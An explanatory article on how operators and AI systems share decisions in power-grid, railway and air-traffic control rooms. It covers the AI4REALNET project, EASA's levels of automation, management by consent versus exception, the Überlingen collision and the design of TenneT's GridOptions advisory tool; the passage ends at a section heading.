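# Human-AI collaboration in safety-critical control rooms: co-learning and joint decision-making

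## Control rooms and the two ways of working with AI

A control room is where trained staff monitor and control a system too large to observe directly, such as a power grid, a railway network, a region of airspace, a chemical plant or a city's ambulance service. The staff responsible for decisions are called operators, and they include grid operators, train dispatchers, air traffic controllers and emergency call-takers. Much of their work is monitoring, but the difficult part is choosing a remedy when events depart from the plan and the system has to keep running.

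Computers have long supplied operators with measurements, alarms and simulations. AI systems now also propose how to fix problems, and some are designed to carry out the fix. Designers have two broad ideas about how people should work with these systems. In joint decision-making, the operator and the AI share decisions as they arise. In co-learning, both also change over time by working with each other.

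AI4REALNET, a research project with EU and Swiss funding, uses both ideas in developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its industrial members include the grid operators RTE (France) and TenneT (Netherlands), the German and Swiss railways, and the Portuguese air navigation company NAV. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*, the project's page on a European AI platform.

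### Three tasks

Every line in a power grid has a thermal limit, the largest current it can carry without exceeding its temperature rating. Above that limit, the metal heats and expands, and after a while protective equipment disconnects the line. The power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, so a local problem can grow into a blackout. Grid operators therefore plan according to the N-1 security rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element. A line carrying an acceptable current may still need relief because it would overload if a neighbouring line failed.

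A remedial action is a step that relieves such a problem. Operators can raise the output of one generator and lower that of another (redispatch), hold back wind or solar power (curtailment), or charge and discharge batteries. They can also switch a substation so that its lines connect to two separate busbars (the conductors that join them) instead of one, which redirects the flow without changing what any power station produces. The difficulty is the number of possible arrangements. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) use a model in which each of the *d* elements at a substation goes to one of two busbars, which gives 2<sup>*d*</sup> arrangements. A single substation with ten elements therefore has 1,024 arrangements, half of them mirror images of the other half.

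Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe how grid engineers mostly search this space by hand, drawing on experience and trying remedies in a simulator. They also have limited time. Each action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. For example, if a line will disconnect in fifteen minutes and a generator needs ten to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose redispatch, but at least fourteen to choose a switching action that works within a minute.

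On the railways, the typical task is rescheduling after a disruption. A train breaks down, or passengers delay its departure, and the trains behind it can no longer keep to the timetable. The dispatcher can change a train's speed, its route, its platform, or the order in which trains pass a junction. Each change affects other trains, some of them far away and much later. According to *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), the Swiss network has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and Germany has over 40,000 train journeys a day. The general rescheduling problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Small delays matter a good deal at this scale, and *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) treats rescheduling as no less critical than drawing up the timetable.

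Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors and assign controllers to each. A sector's capacity depends largely on how much traffic its controllers can monitor. When traffic builds up, a supervisor can split a sector to give each controller fewer aircraft. When traffic thins out or a controller falls ill, the supervisor can merge two sectors. Supervisors can make some of these decisions an hour or two ahead, for instance when the air force has announced that it will close a block of airspace, but they have only minutes to make others. They have no integrated decision-support tool and must piece together information from several platforms.

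Mussi and colleagues compared the three domains in a workshop with the companies that run them, and found the decisions more alike than the networks. All three involve a very large set of possible actions. A simulated grid in the project's benchmark has more than 65,000 separate actions and 200 continuous settings, and in the railway simulator the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of trains. Forecasts of wind, repair times and storm paths are uncertain. Goals also conflict. A dispatcher who holds one train to keep a connection delays another, and a supervisor who admits more aircraft to a sector adds to a controller's workload. Several parties have a say in the decisions, from field crews and neighbouring grids to airlines and the military, and deadlines are strict. The similarities may partly reflect how the scenarios were selected, since the partners had picked them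 as places to use AI, and chemical plants and emergency call centres were not among them.

The domains differ in the harm a bad decision can do. Railway signalling works independently of rescheduling, so a poor choice by the dispatcher or the AI delays trains but cannot put two of them on a collision course. A grid lacks this clean separation, because its protective equipment saves an overloaded line by disconnecting it, which may push the next line over its limit.

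### What the operator has to know

An operator needs situation awareness to choose well under these conditions, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A dispatcher might know that a freight train has stopped, that it blocks a junction, and that two passenger trains will reach the junction in six minutes, but such knowledge quickly becomes outdated.

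A mental model is a person's working understanding of how something behaves, and it lasts longer than situation awareness. Mussi and colleagues write that an operator needs mental models of the network, the colleagues who control other parts of it, the AI, and the operator's own habits and biases. They conclude that a designer can help build an operator's mental model in advance by explaining how a system works, but the operator must keep renewing situation awareness from the live display.

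An operator's model of the AI matters because it governs reliance, which is how far the operator follows the AI. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Mussi and colleagues write about overtrust and undertrust, which are attitudes, whereas reliance is the resulting behaviour, which an observer can count. In their example of overtrust, a grid operator in an emergency relies on the AI's recommendations to deal with a congested line and neglects the manual steps that would have relieved it.

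### Three modes of interaction

The room for such errors depends on what the AI is allowed to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three modes, which AI4REALNET uses across its domains.

In *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and combines information and may select a course of action, but only the operator carries actions out. This mode includes advisory designs, in which the AI informs or recommends and the operator makes every decision. It ranges from a display that draws attention to a weak spot in the network to a program that recommends the single best switching action, which leaves the operator much less to work out.

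In *joint human-AI decision-making*, the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act on a shared task. Communication has to run both ways because each needs information about what the other is doing, when and how. Otherwise, the AI might reroute a train through a platform that the dispatcher has just assigned to another train.

The third mode, *full AI-based control*, still involves a person, despite its name. The AI supplies autonomous functions simple enough for an operator to understand from the outside, and the operator combines them to carry out a task. Ideally the operator never intervenes inside a function, but after a fault the system must be able to fall back to a lower level of automation where a person can control the details. In a railway version, the AI detects problems and reschedules trains by itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such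 as the delay that triggers a new plan.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not rank the three modes. The right mode depends on the domain, the situation and the abilities of both parties, and they expect designers to choose one for each application.

### Co-learning

The three modes describe who does what at a given moment, while co-learning takes place over weeks and months. *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) defines co-learning as a process in which people and AI working together adapt to each other and learn together over time. Both learn about the task, themselves, their partner and how to divide the work.

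*Becoming Team Members*, a study of human-robot teams, breaks the process into two alternating stages. First, the partners observe each other and adjust, often without noticing. Then they communicate about the adjustments and give each other feedback, so that they can deliberately repeat what happened to work. The first stage alone is close to co-adaptation, which *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines as a concurrent change in the behaviour or mental models of at least two parties, in response to changes in the task or the team.

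What it means for a person to learn is familiar enough. On the AI's side it depends on the technique, and the one that dominates in this field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step *t* the program observes the state of the network, *s<sub>t</sub>*, takes an action, *a<sub>t</sub>*, and receives a reward, *R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*). Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps:

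$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

For a power grid, the state would include the load on each line and the positions of the switches, and the reward might fall with every overload and every megawatt of curtailed wind power. Trial and error on a real grid could cause thousands of blackouts, so training takes place in simulators such as Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways, and BlueSky for air traffic. Once trained, the policy produces an action quickly, which is much of its appeal when a line is overheating.

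If developers leave the policy as it is after training, it becomes a frozen model, meaning that its parameters do not change while it is in service. The alternative is in-service learning, in which the model updates itself from operational data during use. A frozen model may still be very capable, and a controller can be good without having learned anything. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a program with no learned decision rule; it simulates the next ten minutes for each promising action and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios on a simulated grid. But neither a frozen model nor a program like this one changes through working with a particular operator.

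### Where the contrast breaks down

Leyli-abadi and colleagues introduce co-learning and joint decision-making as separate designs, but their descriptions of the two overlap. They first describe co-learning as people and AI developing their knowledge together, and joint decision-making as people working alongside an AI that learns independently. When they describe the three modes, they place co-learning within joint decision-making, where operator and AI work on a task in parallel and learn by observing each other. They add that co-learning may require less automation, with an AI that only gives advice for the operator to accept, reject or modify, which is hard to tell apart from the advisory mode.

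The project's own descriptions do not settle the matter. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary of the project's work up to September 2025 published on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, calls the middle level "human–AI co-learning" and omits joint decision-making. Politecnico di Milano, a partner university, does the same. Intelligent Systems and AI in Aviation, a research group in the project, calls that level "joint AI-human learning including adaptive autonomy". In their 2024 position paper, Mussi and colleagues use "co-learning" interchangeably with "teaming" and "cooperation".

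The confusion extends beyond one project. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed the research literature and found that authors use "co-" to mean two different things, "collaborative" and "mutual". About 6% of the papers in their review covered adaptation in one direction only.

The three modes differ in who makes the decisions of the moment. Who changes over time is a separate question. Working together may change what the operator, the AI, or both know or do, and it is co-learning only if both change. If we leave aside full AI-based control, where the AI decides alone, the other two modes can each occur with or without co-learning, which gives four combinations.

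| | AI does not learn from the operator | Operator and AI both learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator decides** | Grid adviser with a fixed method | Grid adviser that learns from feedback |
| **Operator and AI both decide** | Shared train rescheduling with a frozen model | Sector assistant that acts, and learns from supervisors |

GridOptions, a tool that suggests remedial actions in a grid control room, belongs in the first cell. The operator decides, and according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, co-learning has yet to be developed for it.

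In the second cell, the operator remains solely in charge, but the AI adviser can change. AI4REALNET's planned assistant for congested lines would recommend actions and learn continuously from how operators respond to them. This counts as co-learning only if the operators also learn something, perhaps which substations give the most relief.

The railway case shows that joint decision-making without co-learning is a coherent design. Mussi and colleagues describe a version in which the dispatcher and the AI both monitor the traffic and both decide on changes to the schedule. The AI can check the dispatcher's ideas, and the dispatcher can check the AI's against priorities or local facts that it has no data on. Because this arrangement does not require the AI to change, a policy trained in Flatland and then frozen could fill the role. It would fit the description of an AI that learns independently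 and works alongside people.

The planned assistant for airspace sectors, at its higher levels of automation, is an example of the fourth cell. It would carry out plans to split or merge sectors on its own, the supervisor could revise the result, and the assistant would learn from the record of the supervisor's choices. If the supervisor also learns where the assistant's plans tend to go wrong, the two are both deciding and learning together.

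The left-hand column needs a qualification, because people keep changing even when the AI does not. An operator who works beside the same fixed AI for a year will pick up its habits, for better or worse, and may lose some skill in working without it. This learning is one-way, as it is when an AI improves from thousands of corrections while the operators who made them gain nothing.

The two answers also change at different speeds. After a fault, every decision can return to the operator within seconds. Some designs, known as "adaptive autonomy", move authority back and forth during a shift as the workload rises and falls. A system can do all of this without updating its model.

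## Dividing authority between operator and AI

Relieving an overloaded line involves noticing the overload, working out what it threatens, choosing a remedy and carrying it out. The operator and the AI can divide these steps in many ways, and the division determines who has authority at each one.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that a machine can take over four kinds of function. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses their model in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024). *Information acquisition* detects and records data, such as the current on each power line. *Information analysis* draws inferences from the data, for example that a line will overload in half an hour. *Decision-making* chooses among possible remedies, and *action implementation* carries out the choice. If we group the first two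 as sensing, a task consists of sensing, deciding and acting.

Designers can automate each part of a task to a different degree. One grid program might list three switching actions, wait for the operator to pick one, and send the commands to the substation. Another might select a single action and leave the operator to telephone the instructions to the substation. Both do about half the work, but they differ in authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. A program that operates every breaker in the network has no authority in this sense if an operator must approve each action.

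The operator and the AI can also share sensing, deciding or acting. Shared sensing mostly helps, since two observers miss less than one. Shared deciding can work too, if each proposes remedies and checks the other's. Shared acting is more dangerous, and EASA rules it out for any single task. Either the user or the AI may hold a task, and it may later pass from one to the other, but they may never hold it at the same time. In EASA's example, a pilot and an AI share an aircraft's descent. The AI manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not touch the throttle.

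Mussi and colleagues would assign tasks by ability, giving the AI work that needs speed and precision and leaving people the decisions that need judgement, ethical reasoning or knowledge of the context. They add that the operator's tasks must form a psychologically sensible role, with a purpose the operator can see. Current decision-support systems often add to the monotonous monitoring instead. A designer who gives the AI everything it does better may leave the operator watching a screen for hours and then facing the hardest cases without warning. This is a reason to leave the operator some tasks even where the AI is slightly better at them.

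### Consent, exception and the director

Once the AI can carry out an action, the designer has to decide whether it needs the operator's approval first. Under *management by consent*, the AI prepares the action and waits for approval. Under *management by exception*, it announces the action and proceeds unless the operator stops it.

Consent and exception give the same results if the operator examines every proposal in time. They differ when the operator does not answer, for example because a field crew is on the telephone. Under consent, the AI needs approval to act, so the line stays overloaded. Under exception, the AI acts unless the operator objects, so it opens a breaker that nobody has thought about. The choice depends on whether a missed action or an unexamined one would do more harm.

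Mussi and colleagues describe a range of levels for the airspace assistant. Management by consent is in the middle, and at a higher level the supervisor can only revise a plan already in effect. Revision gives the supervisor less control than a veto. It may be enough for sector boundaries, which a supervisor can redraw, but some grid equipment needs a cooldown period between switching operations. An operator who disagrees with the AI's switching action may be unable to reverse it for a while, and the AI will have used up an option the operator wanted to keep.

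Requiring the operator's consent gives them only nominal authority if they approve every request without reading it. It also scales poorly, because if ten programs each ask for approval every few minutes, answering them takes up all of the operator's time.

Another proposal makes the operator a "director", who instructs several AI agents (programs that each pursue their own task) and leaves the detailed steps to them. Mussi and colleagues describe two technical arrangements that could support this role. In a distributed system, each agent manages one region and exchanges messages with its neighbours. In a hierarchical system, a high-level agent sets an aim, such as reducing the load in a region by 20%, and lower-level programs work out which generators to start and where to reroute power. In their example, the AI gives the operator the aim and explains the steps, whereas an operator acting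 as director would set the aim.

The director gives up control over single switches in exchange for control over goals. But agents can each succeed and still produce a bad result together. An agent that relieves one region by pushing power into the next may trigger the neighbouring agent to push it back. A director who sees only that both agents are pursuing their goals will notice this problem late.

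### The aviation agency's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the user keeps. The scheme covers all of aviation, so the user could be a pilot or a controller.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| **1A** Human augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| **1B** Human assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
| **2A** Cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, with decisions under the user's direction | Full |
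| **2B** Collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| **3A** Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and the user can override it after an alert | Limited |
| **3B** Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

Level 1B covers both a program that offers dozens of options and one that suggests a single radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change. The grid adviser GridOptions would fall at this level. In a typical Level 3A case, a person supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alert comes in.

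EASA assigns a system's level according to its highest capability, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The level does not change during operation, even when a design with adaptive autonomy moves authority back to the operator. For example, an assistant that decides by itself on quiet nights and only advises during storms is a 2B system in both conditions.

The levels also do not separate management by consent from management by exception. Level 2A includes an assistant that configures an aircraft for its approach once the pilot has decided on it, which resembles management by consent. It also includes an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot chooses to go around, which is closer to management by exception. A 2A system may therefore either wait or proceed when the user is silent.

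#### Cooperation and collaboration

In cooperation (2A), the AI helps users achieve their own goals, while in collaboration (2B), user and AI pursue a predefined shared goal and work out the solution together. This distinction matters most for control rooms because the AI carries out assigned work in cooperation but takes part in assigning it in collaboration.

EASA distinguishes the *allocation scheme*, which is the full set of tasks that could go to either party, from the *allocation pattern*, which is the set the AI has at a particular moment. For example, the scheme for an AI responsible for altitude might give it access only to the flaps, thrust and autopilot. Within that scheme, the AI might manage only speed during the cruise, but also flaps and thrust during the initial climb. The scheme is fixed at both levels. The pattern is preset at 2A, while at 2B the user and the AI can change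 it in real time.

Suppose an AI is allowed to operate six substations. At level 2A (cooperation), the rules might assign it the three northern ones every night. At level 2B (collaboration), an operator dealing with a failed transformer could ask it to take all the other substations, and it could reply that the operator should keep the one where a crew is working. This exchange would be impossible if the two had different pictures of the network, so EASA requires shared situation awareness and good communication for collaboration. It requires neither for cooperation, although the AI must still report what it has decided or done. EASA acknowledges that an AI has only a "situation representation" and uses "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

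The user can intervene in every action at both levels. At 2A the user can also cross-check every decision, while at 2B the AI makes some decisions relatively independently. Joint decision-making, in which each party must know what the other is doing, is closest to 2B.

Level 2B is also the one that should worry critics of the "teaming" idea. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, reports concerns that the metaphor could lead developers to build systems that people lose control of. He supports collaboration between people and AI, but wants people to keep the leading role and the final decision. A 2B system satisfies this if the final decision means the power to override, but not if it means that a person makes each decision, since the user has given some of them up. EASA still holds the user accountable for the operation at 2B, which raises a difficulty for approval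 and responsibility.

EASA published a draft third issue of its concept paper in June 2026. Its announcement, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (EASA, 2026), still describes Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, gives the same division as before between 2A, where the AI helps with the user's goal, and 2B, where the user and AI share a goal, share situation awareness and communicate.

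The ends of the scale have changed more. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference that September, lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or link to a decision. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft introduces two forms of oversight at Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in after an alert, and in delegated oversight, an independent system stands in for the person. EASA invited comments on the draft until August 12, so the final wording may differ.

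### The Joint Control Framework

A level of automation describes a whole system, but the work in a control room changes from minute to minute. The Joint Control Framework (Lundberg and Johansson, 2021) charts those changes. An analyst draws a "score" with time on the horizontal axis and six levels of abstraction on the vertical axis, then marks perceptions, decisions and actions by people or an AI. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) applies the framework to overloaded grids and also marks the points where the AI presents or suggests something.

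| Level | In a grid control room |
|---|---|
| **6. Frames** | What kind of situation this is, such as congestion, a voltage problem or maintenance |
| **5. Goals** | What the operator wants, such as avoiding overloads or having a backup plan |
| **4. Values** | How well things are going and what to trade off, such as safety against efficiency; the operator's workload |
| **3. Generic** | A reusable plan for reconfiguring a substation |
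| **2. Implementation** | A specific sequence of actions, with its electrical limits and the colleagues needed to carry it out |
| **1. Physical** | The lines, transformers and breakers, and the telephone call that gets one switched |

The levels help because two parties can agree on one and disagree on another. An operator and an AI may both propose opening a certain breaker (level 1), but the operator's goal is to prepare for maintenance and the AI's is to relieve congestion (level 6), so they will disagree on the next step. A score can also show a mismatch in timing, for example when the AI presents a list of breaker positions while the operator is still working out what kind of problem it is.

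### Three patterns for a grid control room

Koster and colleagues used the framework to design three patterns of collaboration for TenneT. In two sessions in its control room, senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended on how much time they had and how certain they were about the problem. A day ahead, they have plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, while close to real time the problem is clear but they have little time to solve it. The researchers concluded that a single style of interaction would not suit both situations.

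The *real-time* pattern begins when an element of the grid fails and others exceed their safety limits. The AI detects the violation and signals that it is urgent. The operator decides to act at once and looks at the remedies the AI has already calculated for the loss of one element. Because that loss has now happened, the operator wants a plan, based on the latest data, that would also survive the loss of a second element (N-2). To get it quickly, the operator limits the search to one region and five minutes. The AI runs the search and shows the results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses a plan.

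In the *intraday* pattern, the AI forecasts congestion for later in the day. The operator reviews the available plans and sees that most of the effective ones share one substation configuration. The operator fixes that configuration and asks the AI to search for a second substation to combine with it. Some congestion remains, so the operator fixes both substations and requests another search. This produces a staggered set of plans, with further steps to take if conditions worsen. The AI then recalculates as new forecasts arrive and alerts the operator when the plan's limits no longer hold.

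The *day-ahead* pattern starts from four forecasts that all predict congestion, but with different severity and in different places. The operator picks two that diverge and requests a set of remedies for each. The two sets differ, so the operator has the AI test each set against the other forecast. Some remedies help in both cases, and after one more search the operator has a plan that covers both forecasts. With a day to spare, the operator waits to carry it out and keeps monitoring how well it would work.

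Operators think at higher levels of the framework when they have more time. They focus on the specific plan in real time, on trade-offs such as cost against risk during the day, and on goals and frames a day ahead. The AI mostly does calculations at the lower levels.

The AI has no decision point in any of the three sequences. It perceives, calculates, suggests, presents and monitors, and its "actions" are searches, never operations on the grid. By the definitions used here, the patterns are advisory designs, although Koster and colleagues call them a first step towards human-AI teaming. On the aviation scale, they would stay at 1B. The patterns extend GridOptions, which currently sends information one way, by letting the operator steer the search and get a new answer.

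These patterns are untested designs. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis they come from, includes expert feedback on the final design. Such feedback can expose an awkward sequence of steps, but only a trial with operators can show whether the patterns relieve overloaded power lines sooner or lead to better choices.

### When there is no time to ask

Dialogue with the AI and approval of an action both take time. They must finish by the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time (how long it needs to take effect). Suppose an operator must clear an overload by 14:30. Switching takes 10 minutes and redispatch takes 25, so the operator must decide by 14:20 to use switching or by 14:05 to use redispatch.

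These times assume that the operator already has a remedy in hand. If the AI must first find one and the operator must then check it, the work has to start earlier. Let *D* be the deadline, *L* the lead time, *c* the AI's computing time and *v* the operator's checking time. Management by consent is feasible only if the AI starts its search no later than

$$t_{\text{start}} = D - L - c - v$$

Say that the AI needs three minutes and the operator six.

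| | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 10 min | 25 min |
| Last time to decide | 14:20 | 14:05 |
| Latest start with a full check | 14:11 | 13:56 |
| Latest start with no check | 14:17 | 14:02 |

If the alarm comes at 14:00, the AI has both proposals ready at 14:03 and the operator finishes checking either one by 14:09. That leaves 11 minutes to spare for switching but is four minutes too late for redispatch, so the operator has time to approve only switching, although both remedies would relieve the same line. A rule such as "the AI always asks first" would in effect rule out redispatch, perhaps unintentionally.

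Management by exception would keep redispatch available, because the AI could announce it at 14:03 and act at 14:05 unless the operator objects. But the operator would have only two minutes to object to an action that takes six minutes to check, so it could go ahead without a full check. A designer who chooses management by exception for urgent cases should not count the veto as a review.

A better way to gain the missing minutes is to shorten the search, as the TenneT operator does in the real-time pattern by restricting it to one region. Another is to do the checking beforehand. If the operator reviewed a redispatch plan for the same overload in the morning, the AI has nothing to compute at 14:00, and the operator only has to confirm that the plan still fits. If that takes one minute, consent is feasible until 14:04. This is a strong practical argument for the intraday and day-ahead patterns,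 which move the analysis to hours when there is time for it. The drawback is that the morning's forecast may have been wrong, and a plan made for a different situation needs a new check.

The same calculation limits the length of a dialogue. Each round of search and review takes nine minutes in this example. An alarm at 14:00 leaves twenty minutes for switching, which allows two rounds, while an alarm at 13:30 allows five. Lead times are also less certain than the example suggests, because a switching action may depend on telephone calls and an operator can speak to only a limited number of colleagues at once. A careful designer would therefore base the calculation on a slow case instead of the average one.

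### How shared authority fails

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb. TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends, and the Boeing's unit issued a command to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

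TCAS follows fixed rules and is not AI, but the problem was divided authority. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear guidance on which instruction took precedence. The controller did not know that his instructions conflicted with those from TCAS, which were not reported to him, and he repeated his own. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had degraded his conflict-warning system and telephone connections. When the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending on a TCAS instruction, he was busy with another aircraft and did not take in the message.

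The first problem was *unclear ownership*. For those 43 seconds, the controller and TCAS were both responsible for the vertical separation of the two aircraft, which EASA's rule of one owner per task is meant to prevent. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. This is a preset allocation of the 2A kind, and the case shows why even a highly collaborative system needs one. Reallocating tasks in real time requires an exchange of messages, and when there isn't enough time for that exchange, only a rule that everyone already knows can settle who decides.

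Mussi and colleagues note that when several grid operators work on one problem, operational rules designate a lead in advance, for instance by geography. An AI that can act also needs a defined place in this hierarchy, and a rule for when two operators give it different instructions.

*Conflicting actions* can occur even when ownership looks clear and each party chooses well. Suppose an operator and an AI both detect an overloaded line, and each switches a different substation at the same moment to relieve it. Either action would have been enough, but together they push too much power onto a third line. Each party acted as if the network would otherwise stay the same. As a safeguard, each can announce an action before taking it, and the system can block a second action on the same problem until the first has taken effect, though this delay counts towards the lead time.

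*Late handover* gives authority to the right party with too little time left to use it. In the 14:30 example, suppose the AI is handling the overload alone and fails to find a remedy. The operator has been busy elsewhere and needs four minutes to understand the situation, then eight to find a switching action by hand. The AI must therefore hand over by 14:08. If it keeps searching until 14:12, the operator will have an answer at 14:24, four minutes after the 14:20 deadline for a decision. The handover needs its own deadline, and the AI must hand over by then even if the next search might succeed. This matters most in 3A systems, where the person steps in only after an alert and may start with no knowledge of the situation.

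## What the AI shows the operator

In the redispatch example, the operator needed six minutes to check a proposal and had only two. How long a check takes depends largely on what the AI puts on the screen. A bare instruction is quick to read but hard to verify, while a page of evidence may take longer to read than the deadline allows.

### Three forms of advice

Suppose a forecast shows a power line overloading at 18:00. The AI could give a single recommendation, such as splitting substation B at 17:30, perhaps with its reasons. The operator can accept this within seconds, which is attractive in an emergency. Checking it takes longer because the operator has to work out the alternatives alone. This form of advice invites over-reliance. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an anchoring effect, in which people who see the AI's answer first give it too much weight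 relative to later evidence. An operator who rejects the recommendation must then look for another remedy with less time left.

The AI could instead list several remedies, with the evidence for and against each. Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The program filters out unlikely options and need not recommend any of the rest. The decision-maker chooses which to examine and asks for the evidence. For example, the AI might show that splitting substation B would reduce the line's load to 90% of its limit, but that a crew is working there. Reading and weighing such evidence for several remedies takes minutes. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI demands more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Operators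 may skim the evidence when they are in a hurry, and even if they read it carefully, they may assume that the list contains every good remedy.

The AI could also criticise a plan that the operator proposes. For example, if the operator suggests splitting substation C, the AI might reply that this would relieve the line but overload another if a transformer failed. Mussi and colleagues recommend giving operators evidence for or against their own hypotheses, partly because it helps them learn. This only works if the operator has enough time and experience to produce a plan. The two may also work on a mediocre plan and never look at a better one. Experts may also dismiss the criticism. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who first formed their own view used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

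Miller's framework allows an AI both to list options and to criticise a proposal, because the decision-maker chooses what to examine. GridOptions, TenneT's grid advisory tool, only lists options.

### How GridOptions builds its list

TenneT's operators check each evening whether the next day's forecast will overload the grid. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of a tool for this task. It covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations, in an area where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. The only remedy it considers is switching substations. A busbar coupler is a switch that joins the busbars in a substation, and opening it splits the substation electrically. A *layout* is the configuration of all nine substations at one moment, and a *plan* gives a layout for every hour of the day.

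The tool tries to minimise five things. Two concern security: line loading with all equipment in service, and line loading after the loss of any one element (N-1). The other three keep the plan simple: the number of points in the day at which anything is switched, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching between one layout and the next.

It starts by screening the layouts. For every admissible layout and every hour, it calculates the line loadings, both with everything in service and after each single failure. For speed, it uses a "DC" load flow, a linear approximation that ignores power losses and voltage differences. It excludes layouts with more than three open couplers, layouts that leave a busbar with fewer than two lines or transformers, and layouts in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

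The remaining results are still too numerous to search for plans, so the tool *filters for layouts that stay valid longest*, a step its developers call "Tetris selection". At each hour it drops the layouts that overload a line. It first selects the layout with the longest unbroken run of valid hours. It then repeatedly finds the hour that the fewest selected layouts cover and adds the longest-lasting layout for that hour, until every hour has enough candidates. A layout that works only from 17:00 to 19:00 can still be selected if few others work at 18:00.

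Next, the tool *joins layouts into plans* by finding shortest paths. It builds a graph in which each node is a layout at a particular hour, and each link leads to a layout at the next hour. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its links:

$$C=\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,c_i(g_{t-1},g_t,t)$$

Here *g<sub>t</sub>* is the layout at hour *t*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the penalty on objective *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on that objective. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, returns the plan with the lowest total penalty for the day. A heavy weight on switching produces a plan that rarely changes the layout, and a heavy weight on loading produces one that changes it more often to gain margin. Because the operator's preferred trade-off isn't known in advance, the tool draws many sets of weights at random and keeps several of the best plans for each.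 It also adds plans that hold one layout all day.

*Clustering* then shortens the list. The tool clusters plans that use the same layouts, whatever their timing, and groups the clusters by the substations they affect. From each group it keeps the best plan on each objective, the best on average, and a few with the fewest switching times. There are usually four or five groups, which leaves 20 to 30 plans. Without the grouping, the list might consist of twenty versions of one good plan with slightly different switching times.

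The commercial simulator that the control room already uses runs a *full load-flow check*, an AC calculation, on the surviving plans. This catches plans that looked safe only because of the approximation, but it cannot recover a good plan that the approximation wrongly ruled out.

Finally, a *comparison table* shows each plan's highest loadings hour by hour, and the number of substations to switch and couplers left open. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. Operators prefer to keep all couplers closed when they can, and the table also includes this default. In one example, the default overloaded lines for many hours, while switching two substations in the morning removed the overload from all but one hour.

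Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often cut the loading on congested lines by 10 to 20% compared with no switching, which would bring a line at 108% of its limit back within it. They also report that the plans improve significantly on those operators often consider, but do not say by how much. These results concern the quality of the plans and do not show whether operators make better decisions with the tool.

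GridOptions only partly fits Leyli-abadi and colleagues' description of it as an application of evaluative AI. Its table sets out the advantages and drawbacks of each plan without recommending one, but the operator can examine only the plans the tool has selected.

### Why operators got a fixed shortlist

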